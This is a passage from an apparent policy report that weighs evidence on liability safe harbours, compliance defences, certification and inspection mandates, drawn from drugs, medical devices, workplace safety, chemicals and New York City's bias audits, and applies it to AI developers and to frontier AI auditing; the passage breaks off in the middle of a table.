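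The AI RMF is broad enough to apply to almost any claim about an AI system, so an AI safe harbour would not fail for the same reason as Maine's. But a judge would find it much harder to check compliance with the AI RMF than with Maine's rule on neck X-rays. Maine's defence lawyers doubted from the start that anyone could write a guideline broad enough for the whole profession to accept but specific enough to decide a case.

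### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Michigan went furthest. Its 1995 law, which took effect in 1996, prevented anyone from winning a product liability suit over a drug that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The drug and its label also had to comply with the approval, the FDA must not have withdrawn it, and the company must not have obtained it by fraud, according to Secrest Wardle's *Michigan Drug Immunity Repeal Gives Shot in the Arm to Plaintiffs’ Bar* (2023). The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* reports that the state's Supreme Court called this "an absolute defense".

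The fraud exception helped few patients. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a patient could use it only if the federal government had found fraud, because policing fraud on the FDA is a federal matter. JD Supra's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity* adds that residents could not easily avoid Michigan's rule by suing elsewhere, because courts in other states applied it to them. Ohio's AI bill also relies on exceptions for firms that mislead the certifier. A state-licensed certifier would not raise the same federal problem, but a claimant would still have to find out what the firm had hidden.

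Supporters in 1995 argued that lawsuits raised insurance premiums, left companies less money for research and held back newer, safer drugs, according to the Michigan Legislature's (2023) analysis of the repeal bill. One state's immunity could have done little about any of this. Michigan has about 3% of the US population, so a company that expected to pay $100m nationwide over a drug would have saved about $3m. The company tests a drug once for the whole country, and a saving that small would hardly change how it does so. For the same reason, researchers would struggle to detect any harm the immunity did to drug safety. The harm to victims is much clearer, because an injured Michigan patient lost her entire claim.

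This is a serious problem for state AI safe harbours too. A developer releases the same model in every state, so a shield in one state gives it only a small fraction of the incentive of a national shield. Residents of that state would give up their claims for very little extra safety. Illinois, which considered such a shield in SB 3444, has less than 4% of the US population.

Michigan's immunity was also politically unstable. Broaddus (2023) notes that legislators introduced at least 19 bills to amend or rescind it between 1999 and 2021. A repeal passed in 2023, by 30 votes to 8 in the Senate and 79 to 30 in the House. The repeal left drug companies with a rebuttable presumption that they are not liable and with caps on damages for pain and suffering. California's legislators made the same change to SB 813, from a full defence to a presumption, while it was still a bill.

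### Medical devices after Riegel

Medical device manufacturers are protected from some lawsuits nationwide, which gives researchers a much better chance of finding an effect. A Medtronic balloon catheter burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its strictest form of review, and a 1976 statute overrides state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by 8 to 1 that the statute bars claims such as negligent design over devices with premarket approval (Congressional Research Service, *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*). Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements.

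To earn this protection, a manufacturer needs premarket approval, which generally requires clinical evidence about the particular device. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey in which the average cost of approval was $75m. *Riegel* is therefore a better guide to certification by a demanding reviewer than to a defence that rests on a firm's own documentation.

The shield seems to have changed what manufacturers sell. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after the ruling, approvals rose more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's theory predicts this, since firms that fear lawsuits may hold back useful products. The rise in approvals doesn't show whether patients gained, because a high-risk device can save some lives and endanger others. Doctors also changed how they used devices, in ways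 that suggest liability had moved from manufacturers to them. The RISE Act, which would protect AI developers when professionals use their products, could similarly shift liability to doctors and lawyers.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell after *Riegel*, compared with lawsuits over high-risk devices that had gone through a lighter review. So the shield reduced lawsuits, although claimants' lawyers tried to get around it by alleging manufacturing defects.

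The same study found that while a major case was active, the firm being sued was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same product category. Other firms in that category cut back about half as much. These cases lasted seven years on average, a long time for patients to wait for a better implant. But the firms kept filing patents, the slowdown did not spread to their other products, and it ended soon after the case did. Part of the delay may come from lawyers advising against redesigns, which can suggest that the old product was defective.

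Devices that firms introduced during and after a lawsuit were also safer, in that deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of their reported problems. Firms also filed more safety-related patents during the case. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate an injury rate. Still, the results fit what critics of safe harbours would expect, because lawsuits slowed firms down but pushed them towards safer products.

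From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of medical device report many problems in bulk to an unpublished database, which collected 5.8 million reports. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but the unpublished ones did not. A law requiring AI firms to report incidents can therefore strengthen private lawsuits if the reports are public, but may do little for them if the state keeps the reports confidential.

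### When devices lost a compliance defence

The best evidence on how a compliance defence affects safety comes from products that lost one. The FDA puts medical devices in three classes by risk. Manufacturers of a moderate-risk (Class II) device usually need the agency's clearance before selling it, and in the 1990s courts often treated that clearance as a defence to lawsuits. When the FDA moved a type of device, such as ventilator tubing, down to Class I, manufacturers no longer needed clearance but also lost the defence. Rogers compared these device types with similar ones whose class did not change.

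Hospitalisations linked to the reclassified devices were 61% to 71% lower than would otherwise have been expected. Deaths may have fallen by 40% to 70%, but this estimate is uncertain because deaths were so rare to begin with (about one every five years for each device type). The chance that a device type had at least one new safety-related patent in a given year roughly doubled.

Rogers gives two reasons to think that liability was responsible for the gains. They came mostly from larger firms, which are more likely to be able to pay damages. And when the FDA reclassified more devices in 2015, after the defence had gone, safety did not detectably change. Devices that moved from the highest-risk class to the middle one kept a compliance defence and did not become consistently safer. One estimate suggests that hospitalisations rose.

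The device manufacturers took more care when compliance stopped protecting them, which is the reverse of the $100m firm's case in the economic example.

The study cannot fully separate the loss of the defence from the end of FDA clearance, which also brought in new competitors and lowered the price of procedures that used the devices. Some manufacturers would also have lost much of their protection without any reclassification, because the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this kind of clearance generally does not block state lawsuits. The 2015 comparison makes it less likely that competition alone explains the result, but it is only one episode.

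The devices were also mature and fairly low-risk, and Rogers finds that age matters. When the outcome is instead the share of reported problems that were serious, the estimates imply an improvement only for device types more than about 63 years old. Engineers may not yet know how a newer device fails, so checks before sale are more useful. A general-purpose AI model is much more like a new device than like ventilator tubing. The study therefore supports continuing to allow lawsuits against AI firms that comply with a standard, but it is weak evidence for relying on lawsuits alone.

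### Harassment policies in court

Employers have a defence to harassment claims that depends heavily on written policies. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the US Supreme Court held that an employer is generally liable when a supervisor harasses an employee. But if the supervisor did not also fire or demote her, or take similar action, the employer can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that she unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure or otherwise avoid harm.

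This test is demanding on paper, since a policy that nobody enforces is not reasonable care, but research on discrimination cases suggests that judges often did not check whether policies were enforced. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated from the mere existence of structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. The paper calls this "judicial deference".

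Krieger, Best and Edelman's (2015) *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* gives more detail on the same opinions. Trained law students recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of policy and practice. They counted deference only if the judge ignored whether a policy worked, called it adequate despite strong evidence in the opinion that it was not, or relied on it after admitting it was flawed. Deference appeared in 20% to 30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

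In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. It also did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The judge acknowledged the first flaw but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

For each employer policy that a judge accepted without scrutiny, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower. An employee with the sample's average chance of 43% would drop to about 20%. The odds were only slightly lower still when the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate, so an untested policy helped an employer almost as much as a good one.

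Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot prove causation, since a judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the policy afterwards. They doubt that this explains everything, because the pattern holds when they compare opinions by the same judge and is stronger among liberal judges, who are otherwise more favourable to employees.

The sample also ends a year after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, so it mostly shows how judges treated policies when those policies were only evidence, not a defence. Deference was more common in cases about intentional discrimination, where no such defence existed, than in harassment cases. This should worry opponents of AI safe harbours as well as supporters, because removing a safe harbour from a bill would not stop judges from deferring to an AI firm's policies. A statute could reduce the problem by telling courts to ask whether a policy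 worked, but a defence that requires only that a policy exist would require that deference.

### Whether the harassment programmes worked

Deference would do little harm if the policies reliably protected employees. Dobbin and Kalev tested this with data on 805 companies from 1971 to 2002, according to the Harvard Gazette (2019). They could not observe harassment directly, so they tracked the share of managers who were women. Because harassment drives women out of their jobs, an effective programme should raise that share over time.

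The 1998 rulings encouraged employers to rely on grievance procedures and training for protection (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020), but the results were mixed. Dobbin and Kalev (2019) report in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* that the number of women managers fell after companies introduced grievance procedures, which surveys suggest provoke retaliation. The number rose after companies trained managers to step in when they saw harassment. Training for all employees, which tended to treat them as suspects, could backfire.

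The share of women in management is an indirect measure, and other things can change it. A company might also introduce a grievance procedure because it already has a problem. Even so, some types of programme helped and others apparently did damage, so a judge who sees that a company has "a harassment programme" learns very little about whether its employees are safer.

Krieger and colleagues cite similar research on equal opportunity programmes. Plans that set concrete goals and made employers accountable for meeting them increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and diversity evaluations had little effect. For AI, this favours a defence based on measured results, such as the health assistant's error rate for kidney patients, over one based on having a testing policy.

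This does not prove that the legal defence caused companies to produce more paperwork, because grievance procedures and training had already spread widely by 1998 and many employers would have had them anyway. The research shows more clearly that courts rewarded formal policies without checking them, and that some of those policies did not work. Employers' lawyers could see from the court decisions that a formal policy was often enough, so they had little reason to advise clients to pay to find out which programmes helped.

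AI firms may be easier to hold to account in one respect. A judge has no simple test for whether a complaints procedure works, but an expert can test a chatbot by asking it 3,000 dosing questions and counting the errors. A safe harbour makes use of this advantage only if it requires such a test.

### How the theory's predictions have fared

The theory predicted that firms doing more than a standard requires would cut back once compliance fully protected them. The device studies are the best support for this, since large manufacturers became safer after losing a compliance defence. They also support the counterargument that liability keeps some products off the market. A legislature that offers AI firms a full safe harbour should probably expect more products on the market and less care from the largest developers.

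The Oregon estimate supports the prediction that a safe harbour changes little when few compliant defendants would lose without it. Maine's project is weaker support than it looks, because almost any theory would predict that a defence covering 1% to 2% of medical practice would go unused.

The employment research partly supports the prediction that basing legal protection on firms' records produces documents more reliably than it improves safety. A full test would compare how much employers' paperwork grew after 1998 with how much harassment fell, but nobody appears to have done this.

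No one has tested the central claim for safe harbours, that they persuade firms to adopt a standard they would otherwise have ignored, or the prediction that harm among protected firms grows as a standard ages. The data-security laws could help test both. A researcher could compare adoption among small firms that operate only in Ohio with adoption among similar firms in a neighbouring state that has no such law, before and after 2018. They could also check whether breaches at protected firms were rising before NIST substantially revised its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024, and fell once firms adopted the revision.

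## Whether standards and mandates change what firms do

A safe harbour or a mandate makes people safer only if following the standard changes how a firm behaves, and researchers have tested whether it does in several other industries.

Comparing firms that follow a standard with firms that don't can give the wrong answer about the standard's effect. Suppose certified factories have two injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified factories have four. The standard may have halved injuries, or the factories that applied for certificates may already have been more careful. Economists call the second explanation a selection effect. Selection can also make a standard look less effective than it is, if firms with bad records join to improve their image. Researchers therefore compare how firms changed after joining with how similar firms that didn't join changed over the same years.

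A certificate is useful to a jury as a sign of reasonable care only if certified firms are safer than others, whatever the reason. For a legislature to justify protecting firms from lawsuits in return for adopting a standard, adoption must also change what those firms do.

### The chemical industry's pledge

In 1989, the main US chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

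Like the AI RMF, the codes described how firms should work but did not set the results they had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. Each firm assessed its own progress annually and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the firm had to check the report, and the association had not expelled any firm for falling short.

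King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, evaluated the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They took the emissions that facilities must report to the federal government, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox had expected this, because such firms had the most to gain from a kind of informal insurance. A member accused of negligence could answer that it followed accepted practice. A statutory safe harbour would make that insurance formal, so it would presumably attract such firms even more.

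Members of Responsible Care reduced their emissions more slowly, relative to their peers, than non-members did, so the programme cannot be credited with attracting dirtier firms and speeding up their improvement. The gap was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is therefore weak. There is better evidence that it failed to speed up their improvement, although members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly.

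Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a study of members alone could easily have credited Responsible Care with the improvement.

By 2002, the association had replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

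### Seals for websites

Outside certification does not solve the problem if the certifier barely checks. In the 2000s, websites could display a privacy seal from a certifier such as TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites for spam, unwanted software and similar abuses.

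Of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and complexity. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own reports about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and the tests did not measure what TRUSTe promised. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It also said that one of the four bad members Edelman had named was on its list by mistake and had never held a seal. The point about privacy is fair, but customers tended to take the seal as a general sign of good conduct. They could make the same mistake with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

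A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 of its 287 sites failing (about 1%), though numbers this small could be due to chance. It examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements. It was also slow, issuing only 631 certificates in total, and it later closed to new applicants. A state that wants independent verification organisations to assess thousands of AI products may likewise find that thorough checks limit how many products those organisations can assess.

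Edelman's data mostly concern selection. They show who held a seal, and cannot show whether getting one made a site better or worse.

### Safety certificates for workplaces

The most encouraging evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a process standard, and an outside body can certify that a firm meets it.

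*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, a company that sells such certificates. Before certification, these workplaces already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, a selection effect in the opposite direction from the one in Responsible Care.

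Viswanathan and colleagues also estimate that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about as likely to seek a certificate, and compared how their safety records changed.

Matching cannot rule out every other cause. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and fix the machines. The result also may not hold everywhere. Among about 5,000 Spanish firms, certification to the same standard was only loosely connected with accident rates, and it was more common in industries with worse records.

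Another reason to expect less from ISO/IEC 42001 is that a firm adopting it may lose little when its product harms someone. When a worker is hurt, the employer loses her labour and usually pays more for insurance, so it saves money if it learns from an audit how to prevent injuries. The maker of the AI health assistant loses little when a patient takes the wrong dose, unless the patient sues or the error becomes public. A full safe harbour would remove the threat of a lawsuit as soon as the firm adopted the standard.

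### What inspectors add to a mandate

The best evidence on mandates also comes from workplace safety. Regulators cannot inspect every employer, so some regulators choose which ones to inspect at random, which removes most of the selection problem.

In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The ranges of uncertainty are wide, from about 2% to 18% for injury rates and from 8% to 51% for costs. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

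The design of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* was less random than the title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its names, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. A Department of Labor review of the same name therefore rates the evidence only "moderate", but still concludes that inspections caused at least part of the fall in injuries.

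A later study with a cleaner design got almost the same result. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a programme in which OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and assigned some of the inspections randomly. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

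Those two figures imply that an uninspected workplace in the programme had about 27 serious injuries in five years. At a workplace with three, the same 9% reduction would prevent about a quarter of an injury, and the visit might not be worth the inspector's time. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. Similarly, an AI regulator with a small staff would do more good by inspecting a dosing assistant with a million users than by spreading its visits evenly among everyone who uses AI.

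Other research also links inspections to fewer injuries. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 publications from Europe and North America and pooled the suitable results with those of older studies. Inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injuries and a 32% lower risk of breaking safety rules, though the second estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect on injuries may look so much larger than 9% because many of the pooled studies were not randomised.

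All these studies compare inspected and uninspected employers subject to the same law, so they measure the benefit that inspection adds to a mandate. A mandate without inspections would not produce that benefit.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City passed Local Law 144, an AI mandate, in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about it.

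The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67. Employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though it could still be sued under ordinary discrimination law.

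For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

More than 370 employers had no report, but that doesn't mean they all broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does that. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, may believe that a manager's final say puts it outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and this is what "null compliance" in the title refers to. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. That is reassuring only if employers with worse results published them too, but those employers had an obvious reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

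An employer can exclude some of its historical data from an audit, such as data from a particular period, as long as it discloses this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules mostly let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability among the law's practical problems. They sell software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in it but also first-hand experience of its audits.

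The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had received only two complaints about these tools in roughly two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because a rejected applicant who gets no notice does not know that software was involved. The fines were also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although they can build up daily. New York's experience fits well with the economic theory's prediction that a mandate does little where nobody inspects. It is weaker evidence against bias audits themselves, since the city hardly tried to find out which firms had to do one.

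### What AI developers did with their promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on safety. The companies faced no penalties under the commitments for breaking them, and nobody was assigned to monitor compliance.

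Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

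The scores measure only what companies disclose. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so gets no credit, even though most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. Other scores are too high. Companies scored best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either, so they met most of the indicators automatically.

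All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Even OpenAI, which had the top score, got no credit for reporting its model's limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk that the commitment listed.

Wang and colleagues did not score the companies for the period before 2023, so these figures can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. This gap looks a lot like selection, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

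Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and disagreed on about a quarter of them. They attribute much of this disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. A court that has to decide whether a firm "substantially complied" with the AI RMF, as the Texas defence requires in some cases, can expect similar disagreement between experts who have read the same documents.

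### Safety frameworks, SB 53 and adoption of the two standards

Developers' own safety frameworks now matter more than the White House commitments, because California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow such frameworks since January 2026. Developers had an uneven record before that. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of them promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. xAI published only a draft, then missed its own May deadline for the final version and released it in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation weeks later.

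Outsiders can easily spot a missed deadline, but it is much harder for them to find out whether a developer ran a promised test or acted on the result. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI, for example, became a dispute over what the framework meant. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI would also have breached SB 53. That complaint and California's suit are both allegations about one company, so they don't show how often developers in general follow their frameworks.

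SB 53 is unlikely to produce that figure by itself, because it does not require an outside audit. Evidence of a breach will tend to come from whistleblowers, incidents, or people who compare a framework with a model report line by line. Illinois will have better evidence once its yearly audits start in 2028.

Adoption rates for the AI RMF also need careful interpretation, because surveys rely on what firms report, and firms can mean very different things when they say they follow the framework. Two surveys could therefore report very different rates without either being wrong.

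Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are easier to count, though each covers only the products or operations named in it. By spring 2025, holders included Anthropic, Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. All four had met at least two-thirds of the White House indicators. Because some early certificates went to firms that already disclosed more than most, they are poor evidence of how the standard would affect a firm that scored 37%.

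### How much an auditor can verify

It is still hard for outsiders to check AI developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

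Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. The second level requires auditors to see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception. In January 2026 they judged that the first level was the highest anyone in AI had reached, and that the third and fourth were not yet feasible.

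Suppose a frontier developer made the health assistant, and its file contains three claims. The first is that the assistant made no serious errors on 500 questions from kidney patients. An auditor can check this fairly well by writing 3,000 new questions and counting the errors. The second is that patients are using the version the firm tested. An auditor can confirm this on the day of the audit, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the developer changes the system. The third is that the file includes every test the firm ran. To confirm this, the auditor would have to be sure nobody had left out a bad result, which is close to what the fourth level requires.

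Several of the bills depend on the third kind of claim. Ohio's bill would let a patient overcome the firm's protection by proving that the firm hid a newly identified risk from its verifier. The patient would have to uncover the risk through a lawsuit, when a professional auditor may have been unable to find it even with the firm's cooperation.

Even limited outside testing has been useful. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found safety problems before a release and the developers then addressed them. Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so it is unsurprising that they favour more of it. But they also openly say that today's audits can establish little, an admission that does not help them promote auditing.

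One argument for mandating audits is that they work best when nearly every developer takes part. If auditing is optional, careful companies pay for it while careless ones save the money and make the same claims about safety. Short of a mandate, large customers such as governments could insist on audits.

### Conditions that make adoption matter

The nuclear power industry had a counterpart to Responsible Care that apparently worked. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research crediting it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. There were also few operators, and they barely competed with each other. Frontier AI has few developers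 too, but they compete fiercely.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested how regulators affect self-regulation, using US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Firms were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Firms with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so.

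Firms were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is a problem for both mandates and safe harbours, because a firm that adopts a standard to avoid a fine or lawsuits may do the minimum, although Short and Toffel did not study firms trying to avoid lawsuits. They conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, so the finding does not mean that penalties are useless. Their results suggest that regularly inspecting all firms does more for compliance than pressing individual firms to sign up.

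Who pays the certifier seems to matter less than whether the certifier inspects the firm in person. Firms generally pay for their own OHSAS 18001 audits, just as websites paid TRUSTe, yet those audits were still associated with fewer injuries. A factory auditor has to visit the site, while TRUSTe could issue a seal based largely on a form. An AI certifier that only reads the developer's file would be more like TRUSTe.

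This favours a safe harbour in which protection depends on an outside test and the state can inspect some of the protected firms at random each year. Neither step would do much about firms with the worst records, which are the least likely to keep their promises. A legislature worried about those firms needs a mandate with inspectors.

These conclusions about chemicals and workplaces all rest on records that firms had to keep for some other reason. King and Lenox used compulsory emissions reports, and the workplace studies used injury records and insurance claims. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be impossible in many industries. AI is one of them for now, because SB 53 and the other frontier laws require reports only of critical incidents. To learn whether its safe harbour or mandate works, a legislature will have to require firms to report ordinary errors as well, preferably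 starting a year or two before the law takes effect.

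## Experiments with mock jurors and surveys of opinion

Where no statute gives a safety standard legal force, its value to a firm depends largely on how jurors react to it. Hurwitz and Lu, in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions and found that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive". But those decisions seldom reveal what jurors thought of the evidence. Researchers have therefore given people short written cases that differ in a detail or two and compared their answers.

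### Car makers that counted the deaths

The experiment closest to the case of an AI firm with a risk file involved a car company. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate risk analysis*, asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service whether the company deserved punitive damages. It had not adopted a safer electrical system that would have cost $40m, or $400 a car, and saved ten lives (Viscusi 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*). The courts had already awarded victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. Each person read one version of the case. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up with 206 people.

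| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1m |
| An analysis that valued each life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5m |
| An analysis that valued each life at $3m, the road safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10m |
| An engineer's analysis that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3m |
| An analysis, plus an explanation of how similar studies had made the cars safer | 76% | $1m |

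Saving ten lives was worth $30m by the regulator's method, less than the $40m cost, so the company was entitled to leave the design alone. The median award against it was still ten times the award against the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects that the figure of $3m per life acted as an anchor, because jurors wanted a penalty larger than the price the company had put on a life. The AI health assistant's file could have the same effect. A juror may read a tolerance of one serious dosing error per 1,000 answers as the number of patients the firm was willing to hurt.

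The mock jurors may instead have been punishing companies for knowing about the danger, which the law allows, since punitive damages often depend on such knowledge. The company that did no analysis "did not believe" the risk would be significant, while the others had estimated the deaths, so the experiment can't separate punishment for knowledge from punishment for the analysis itself. AI firms that publish what they know also risk having that knowledge used against them. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) argues that OpenAI's system card, which describes its safeguards and the remaining risks, will be hard to reconcile with the company's defence in a lawsuit by Nippon Life.

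MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the result unsurprising after the outcry over the Ford Pinto, which Ford had declined to make safer for $11 per car. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, is more critical of the wider research programme that included Viscusi's work. Exxon paid for much of that research and cited it in its own litigation over punitive damages. Many of the experiments gave participants a page or less of facts, mostly favourable to the victim, and several did not let them deliberate. In other experiments, awards tended to fall when the defence proposed its own, lower figure.

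Viscusi's last scenario supports Vidmar on this point, because the median award fell back to $1m once people heard the company's side. Vidmar also reports that Florida's state courts awarded punitive damages only about 23 times a year from 1989 to 1998. About 7% of those awards, or fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases, so the huge award that a firm might fear for keeping good records is rare.

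Firms may fear litigation anyway. A General Motors memo told staff to keep words such as "dangerous", "defect" and even "safety" out of their reports. Viscusi thinks fear of litigation helped produce this culture, though he accepts that nobody has established the link. A lawyer could easily give an AI firm the same advice about its risk assessments, which would make them much less useful to the engineers.

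### Doctors who followed the standard or the software

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested a different kind of standard, customary medical care. In its scenarios, a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer consults the hospital's AI system, which recommends either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

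Tobia and colleagues analysed responses from 1,356 US adults after excluding about a third of those who finished, nearly all for failing comprehension checks. The results held with everyone included, which matters because a court can't exclude jurors who misunderstand the case. Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored highest, at 5.77, and those who rejected it scored lowest, at 3.87. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who gave it scored 5.09 and those who kept to the standard dose scored 4.55.

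In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The average ratings can be split into the points a doctor gained by giving standard care and those gained by following the AI.

| Sample | People | Gain from standard care | Gain from following the AI |
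|---|---|---|---|
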